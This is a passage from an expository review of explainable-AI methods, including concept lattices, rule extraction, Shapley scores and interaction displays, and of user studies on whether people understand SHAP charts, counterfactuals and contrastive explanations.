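If we use raw logits, a feature that raises all classes equally can pass the threshold for every class, unless we first subtract its average effect across classes.

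No threshold can recover feature interactions that are missing from the scores. The formal concept "fur, floppy ears" means only that both features passed the threshold for the same classes. The model might need both (a logical AND), or either one might be enough.

### Rules and scores from lattices

The rows of the table can also be individual cases. In *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, Kwuida and Ignatov (2021) learn credit rules from eight applicants, four with a positive outcome and four with a negative one. Each column is a feature such as "high salary" or "secondary education". A positive rule is a set of features that forms a formal concept among the positive cases, where no negative case has all of those features. Negative rules are defined the same way, with the positive and negative cases swapped.

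The shortest positive rule is "high salary", which three applicants support. The negative rules include "secondary education" and "male with a low salary". A middle-aged man with secondary education and a low salary matches both of these rules, so the method classifies him as negative. An older man with secondary education and a high salary matches a positive rule and a negative one, so the method does not classify him. Kwuida and Ignatov consider this an advantage in medicine and finance, where a wrong decision can have serious consequences.

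The rules don't show how much each feature matters, so Kwuida and Ignatov add Shapley values. For example, let $v(S)$ be −1 if the features in $S$ are enough to match a negative rule and 0 otherwise. The middle-aged man's secondary education gets −2/3, being male and having a low salary get −1/6 each, and his age gets 0. Education correctly ranks first because it is enough by itself to match a negative rule. But the scores don't show that being male and having a low salary count only as a pair, so they are best shown alongside the rules.

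Radja, Djouadi and Tabia (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis*, use lattices to explain classifiers that can give an input several labels at once. For each input, the method:

1. finds its nearest neighbours in the data and collects the classifier's predictions for them
2. makes a yes/no table with a column for every pair of a label and a feature
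3. computes the formal concepts and removes redundant ones
4. derives "decisive attribute sets", which should be minimal sets of features that are enough for a label
5. turns these sets into IF–THEN rules, each with the share of neighbours that it covers

It also scores each feature for each label. The score is the share of the cases in the label's formal concepts that are also in a concept containing both the label and the feature. In a small medical example, a loose cough scores 1 for the lung disease COPD, wheezing 0.5 and shortness of breath 0.25.

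Radja and colleagues tested the method on programming questions from Stack Overflow, restaurant reviews from Yelp and aviation safety reports. For one programming question, a classifier labelled 36 of the 50 neighbours "MySQL", and the method found 17 decisive sets. The word "sqlalchemy", the name of a database tool, formed a rule that covered 18% of the neighbours. The word "change" also formed a rule by itself, based on a single question.

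These sets are much weaker than the sufficient reasons of Zhang and Darwiche. The method never changes a feature to see whether the prediction changes, so a set may describe only what a few neighbours have in common. The sets aren't always minimal either. In the medical example, one of the two decisive sets for COVID contains the other plus two more symptoms.

The scores have a similar weakness, because they don't account for cases without the label. By the same formula, fever scores 0.86 for asthma, although 5 of the 11 patients with fever in the table aren't predicted to have asthma. The method also can't explain a prediction that depends on a missing symptom or word, because it uses only features that are present.

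The explanations also grow with the size of the neighbourhood. The number of decisive sets for "MySQL", averaged over ten programming questions, rose from about 1 with 10 neighbours to 43 with 100. The computation took less than a quarter of a second per question, but for the aviation reports, which have 500 features and 22 labels, it took between 42 seconds and 20 minutes with 100 neighbours, depending on the classifier.

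### The size of a lattice

With $k$ classes, a lattice can have up to $2^k$ formal concepts, one for each possible group of classes. Lattices built from real tables are far smaller than this, but their diagrams can still be unreadable. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 50 animal classes and 85 attributes. The dataset's lattice has 64,315 formal concepts, about fifteen times the number of entries in the original table (4,250).

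The lattice took only 37 seconds to build, but it is hard to read. One solution is to draw it only for the classes in question, since three classes have at most eight formal concepts. Another is to keep only the concepts where a class or a feature first appears, which leaves at most 135 for the animals. But this can remove informative groups. For example, it would remove the concept shared by Earth, Mars and Pluto, because each planet first appears further down the lattice and the two features they share first appear further up.

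Vemuri and colleagues avoid the problem by using the lattice to train a model, so nobody has to read all of it. Their model is a neural network that predicts readable attributes, such as "has whiskers", and then uses them to predict the class. Such networks usually learn all the attributes at a single layer, but theirs trains early layers on sets of attributes that many classes share and later layers on more specific sets. For a photograph of a cat, the network might first narrow the classes down to furry animals with whiskers, and then to domesticated ones.

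This raised accuracy over a standard network of this kind, from 88.3% to 91.9% on 100 ImageNet classes and from 90.4% to 92.1% on the animals, though another variant reached 93.1% on the animals. When the network rules out the right class at an early layer, correcting attributes at that layer fixes more errors than correcting them at the last layer.

The lattice may not be essential. When Vemuri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to arrange the attributes from general to specific, the resulting networks were about as accurate as those built with the lattice. They argue that the lattice still makes the network rely more on its attributes. On ImageNet, switching off 1% of the attributes cut the lattice network's accuracy from 91.9% to 60.6%, compared with a fall from 91.5% to 89.2% for GPT-4's hierarchy. On the animals, however, accuracy fell by less than one point with either hierarchy. The 31-point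 drop on ImageNet could also mean that the network is fragile.

### Shorter rules with intermediate features

A long rule becomes easier to take in if we give names to groups of its conditions. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, do this automatically by inventing intermediate features. They illustrate it with a classic puzzle about telling eastbound trains from westbound ones. One rule has four conditions: a train is eastbound if it has a short car, a closed car, a car with three wheels and a car with a triangular load. The structured version is:

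- Eastbound, if $A$ and $B$
- $A$: has a short car and a closed car
- $B$: has a car with three wheels and a car with a triangular load

The main rule now has two conditions instead of four. Replacing $A$ and $B$ with their definitions gives back the original rule, so the explanation is exactly as faithful as before. But the total number of conditions has risen from four to six, so the new version helps only if the groups make sense. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer groups that keep together the properties an expert judges most relevant.

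Intermediate features can save much more when they contain alternatives. If a loan has three requirements and there are two ways to meet each, a flat list needs eight rules with three conditions each, or 24 conditions. With a named feature for each requirement, one main rule with three conditions and six short definitions are enough. The invented features of Srinivasan and colleagues can't provide this saving because they contain only ANDs.

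Splitting a rule into features can also change its meaning. "Has a car that is both short and closed" is stricter than "has a short car and has a closed car", which could refer to two different cars. A train with a long closed car and a short open one satisfies only the second version. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the two versions as interchangeable in one of their examples.

They tested their method on neural networks that predict properties of molecules from thousands of yes/no features, using seven datasets. For each molecule, they looked for a rule that agreed with the network's predictions for similar molecules. When "similar" meant differing in at most five features, the rules averaged one to three conditions and agreed with the network 87% to 99% of the time. However, each molecule had on average only 3 to 19 similar molecules, depending on the dataset, and a short rule can easily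 fit three cases.

Rules this short contain little that can be grouped. Intermediate features played a noticeable part only when Srinivasan and colleagues allowed differences in up to ten features, which made the rules longer. The method then chose a structured explanation for 36% of the molecules in a dataset on cancer risk, 4% in one on mutations, and none in the other five datasets.

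## Whether people can use structured explanations

Adding accurate information about a model to an explanation may not help readers understand the model better. Faithfulness scores measure only how accurately an explanation reflects the model. To test whether readers understand it, researchers usually ask them to predict the model's output for a given input, or how the output will change when the input changes.

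Plain lists often fail to help people predict a model, even when the lists are correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested explanations that highlighted a stretch of time, with some highlights moved away from the stretch that mattered. A moderate shift made people worse at predicting the model, and larger shifts made little further difference. Even when the highlight was correct, only some participants predicted well.

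Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) could edit examples and watch the predictions and explanations change. They still predicted the model's output on new examples only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help. This was true even for a linear model that gives each word its own weight. Such a model has no interactions for an explanation to omit, so adding interaction scores can't fix every case where a list of feature scores fails to help people.

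### What readers take from a list

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people in the United Kingdom to read four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of the two.

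| Explanation | Example of a settled statement | Correct on settled statements | Example of an open statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of overall importance | Glucose is the most important factor | 68% | Raising body-mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk |
| Map of predictions for two features | Raising this person's glucose to 135 would change the prediction | 85% | These two features are the most influential |

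The other two explanations were harder to read. Participants judged 53% of the settled statements correctly with a counterfactual, which describes a small change that would alter the prediction, and 50% with the model's own formula or tree.

The order was different for the open statements. With the counterfactual, 39% of participants recognised that they couldn't infer the answer, and significantly fewer did so with the bar chart or the map. Participants who misjudged the open statement about the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised the chart's limits. But each explanation came with its own statements, and some may have been easier to misjudge than others. The results are therefore better evidence that people over-read bar charts than that they over-read bar charts more than other formats.

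*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake. When asked what would happen to a predicted house price if a feature increased, 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall. SHAP scores can't show this, because they describe the contribution of the feature's current value. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime lowers prices. If so, a better chart may not prevent the error.

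Readers can also treat the bars as factors to change separately. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople in the Vancouver area about twelve kinds of explanation, shown on cards. All 32 understood the attribution bars. But one participant, looking at a prediction of diabetes risk, said she would work on her blood sugar and not her calorie intake if calorie intake had the lower score. That could be a poor plan if the prediction depends on the two in combination.

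### Richer drawings of the same scores

Collaris and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to compare three displays in the SHAP software. The first is an ordinary bar chart. The second, a waterfall plot, lays the bars end to end from the average prediction to the actual one, so the reader can see them add up. The third, a force plot, puts the positive and negative scores on a single line, pointing in opposite directions.

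The two experiments had 546 participants (267 and 279), all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw two of the displays and answered nine questions about each. The questions covered which features mattered most, which raised or lowered the price, and what the scores of several features added up to.

The waterfall plot had no clear advantage over the bar chart, even on questions about sums, although it did slightly better when people saw it second. The force plot did worse in the first experiment, mainly among people who saw it first. For the second experiment, Collaris and colleagues changed the direction of the waterfall and force plots, but this made no notable difference. People who reported knowing more about AI found the displays more informative but scored slightly lower.

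These are good reasons to draw single-feature scores as plain bars. But all three displays contain the same scores and none shows an interaction, so the result isn't evidence against interaction scores.

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven machine-learning developers, who first saw the usual ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value. The developers then saw it beside three other rankings, based on the range of each feature's scores, that range excluding the top and bottom 5%, and how often the feature was among the top three for an individual case.

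The rankings differed in useful ways. In a model of income, capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gains ranked third by the mean but were among the top three features for only 20% of people.

Most of the developers described the model by its top few features when they were shown one ranking. They became less sure that they understood the model when they were shown four, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. One developer reported no longer knowing which ranking to trust. Another went on to find patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is almost certainly a data error.

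Beeswarm plots on the first screen had already contained much of this information without shaking the developers' confidence, so making the disagreement easy to see apparently mattered. The developers also worried that comparing rankings would take too long in their jobs, though the study did not measure the time. Nor did it test whether their second descriptions of the model were more accurate than their first, so it is unclear whether their doubt was useful.

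### Displays that show combinations

One card in the study by Jin and colleagues was a heat map with one feature on each axis and the prediction shown by colour. Only a few of the 32 participants (the paper gives no exact number) could read it correctly. Yet some participants wanted the information it contained. One objected to a curve of price against house size because a small new house can be worth more than a large old one.

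In the study by Xuan and colleagues, 85% of participants judged the map's settled statement correctly, which seems to contradict this. But the example the study gives was an easier task. It held body-mass index fixed and asked about glucose alone, so readers only had to find one point and see which side of a boundary it was on, without working out how the effect of one feature depended on the other. Participants also tended to assume that the map showed the two most important features, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used.

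In interviews by Jin and colleagues, several participants found short IF–THEN rules close to human explanations, but longer rules quickly lost this advantage. One participant said that a pair of contrasting examples helped with remembering the differences between two similar birds, but also that the pair was confusing and might lead to remembering the wrong thing.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) is a more ambitious display that builds up an interaction one feature at a time. The researchers drew its requirements from the literature and discussions with three machine-learning experts. It had to make interactions understandable, separate positive from negative contributions, and highlight what was unusual about the case.

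Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals, and we want to explain its prediction for a winter weekend:

1. FINCH draws the average prediction for each hour of the day, which peaks at rush hour.
2. The user adds "weekend". FINCH draws a new curve from similar cases only, and the rush-hour peaks give way to one in the afternoon.
3. The user adds "winter", and a third curve shows how the pattern changes again.

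The plot keeps only the overall curve, the previous curve and the new one, and colours the change. Each new curve uses at least the 50 most similar cases, so the display can show more than two features without a new axis for each.

FINCH uses only real cases, which avoids impossible combinations such as July in winter. But as a result, it mixes interaction in the model with dependence in the data, as conditional replacement does.

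Five machine-learning experts tried the display, including one who had helped with the requirements. They quickly understood the curves for one added feature, and with some help they could all interpret the curves for several. They gave the display a usability score of 82 out of 100. However, all five struggled with an optional view that separates a new feature's own effect from its interaction with the others, which a ranked list doesn't show. Only three felt they understood this view in the end. The evaluation had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the experts would have drawn worse conclusions from a SHAP chart.

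### Predicting the model with more than a list

Few experiments have tested whether structured explanations help people predict a model better than plain lists do. Some studies measure which explanation people prefer. In *Can I trust you more?* (2018), evaluators compared ordinary LIME explanations with versions that merged some words into a single interaction, and they chose the version with the interaction 65% of the time. But preference is a poor guide to usefulness. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses and found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate a model's response to a changed input, although LIME did help people predict models that used tabular data.

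*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) came closer to a direct test. Its method repeatedly splits a text where the interaction between neighbouring parts is weakest, which produces a tree of phrases. For the review "a waste of good performance", LIME picked out "waste", while the tree identified "waste of good" as the most important phrase and so showed how the model handled "good". Nine crowd workers used the top features from each method to guess a classifier's predictions for 100 reviews. This tests whether phrases are more informative than words, but not whether people can read the tree.

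The clearest evidence is for contrastive explanations. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) studies GPT-2's choice of the next word. After "Can you stop the dog from", an ordinary explanation of "barking" mostly highlights "from", which rules out words of the wrong grammatical form. An explanation of why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and one of why it chose "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

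In one experiment, people saw the start of a text and two easily confused words that could come next, and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. The experiment used 20 such word pairs, and people saw either no explanation, an ordinary one or a contrastive one. Contrastive explanations significantly improved their guesses. But participants saw an explanation of the same choice they were guessing, so they may have learned to recognise the model's answer from the highlights without being able to predict its choices in other texts.

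Contrastive attributions have a practical advantage over the other formats because they still give one score per word, so readers have no more to take in than with an ordinary list. Readers have to learn a new kind of picture to use an interaction graph or a concept lattice, and neither seems to have had a comparable test.

Some researchers now use software in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains one model to a second model and scores each type of explanation by how much it improves the second model's predictions. Earlier work found that such scores correlate with human judgements of usefulness. This is a cheap way to check whether an explanation contains usable information, but it can't show whether people can read the explanation, because a model may easily use a table of 200 coefficients that most people couldn't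 follow.

### Showing structure on request

Showing explanations in stages may give readers more detail without overwhelming them. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) tested this with 30 data-science practitioners. They saw a model's predictions of whether 12 hospital patients with COVID-19 would develop a kidney injury, and judged whether each prediction was right. The model was wrong about six of the patients.

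The first screen showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The second added a curve showing how the prediction would change with the most important feature. The third added Shapley values and a curve for another feature. Between the first screen and the third, correct judgements rose from 52% to 66%, and the share of "definitely" answers from 23% to 35%.

Everyone saw the screens in the same order, so some of the gain may come from having more time to think. The researchers also chose patients for whom three experts largely agreed on what the explanations implied. Even so, accuracy fell for one patient after the second screen and for another after the third. Of the 21 participants who described drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of dealing with so many explanations.

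A short list is therefore easy to justify when the reader has a simple question. Someone checking whether a model relies on snow to recognise wolves needs only a few features, and more detail would take longer to read and create new opportunities for error. A short list is hardest to justify when the reader will use it to decide what to change. A loan applicant who sees two equal bars has to guess whether fixing one problem is enough, and the studies of bar charts suggest that many people would be confident in their guess.

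Showing structure on request is a sensible compromise. Collaris and colleagues suggest starting with a bar chart and letting readers open further detail. A participant in Jin and colleagues' study wanted to click on any two features to see how they were related, and wanted the software to point out the pairs that mattered. FINCH already does something similar when it ranks the features a user could add next by interaction strength.

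This approach depends on people knowing there is something to ask for. Those who over-read a bar chart are often sure of their answer, so they have little reason to click. The first screen should warn them. If a lender's model predicts a risk only when income is low and debt is high, a bracket could join the two bars with the note "fixing either one removes this risk". If either problem is enough to create the risk, the note would be "you need to fix both". The bracket would appear only when the scores don't reproduce the model's outputs, so an additive model would keep its plain list. Sejong Oh's labels, such as "amplified" and "redundant", could serve the same purpose, but they too are untested on users.

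These two lending models would make a good experiment because their ranked lists can be identical. When people who see only the list are asked what happens if an applicant fixes one problem, they can only guess which model they are dealing with. If people who also see the bracket answer correctly, the improvement must come from the added structure. The experiment should also include an additive model, to check that people who have learned to look for combinations don't see them where there are none.
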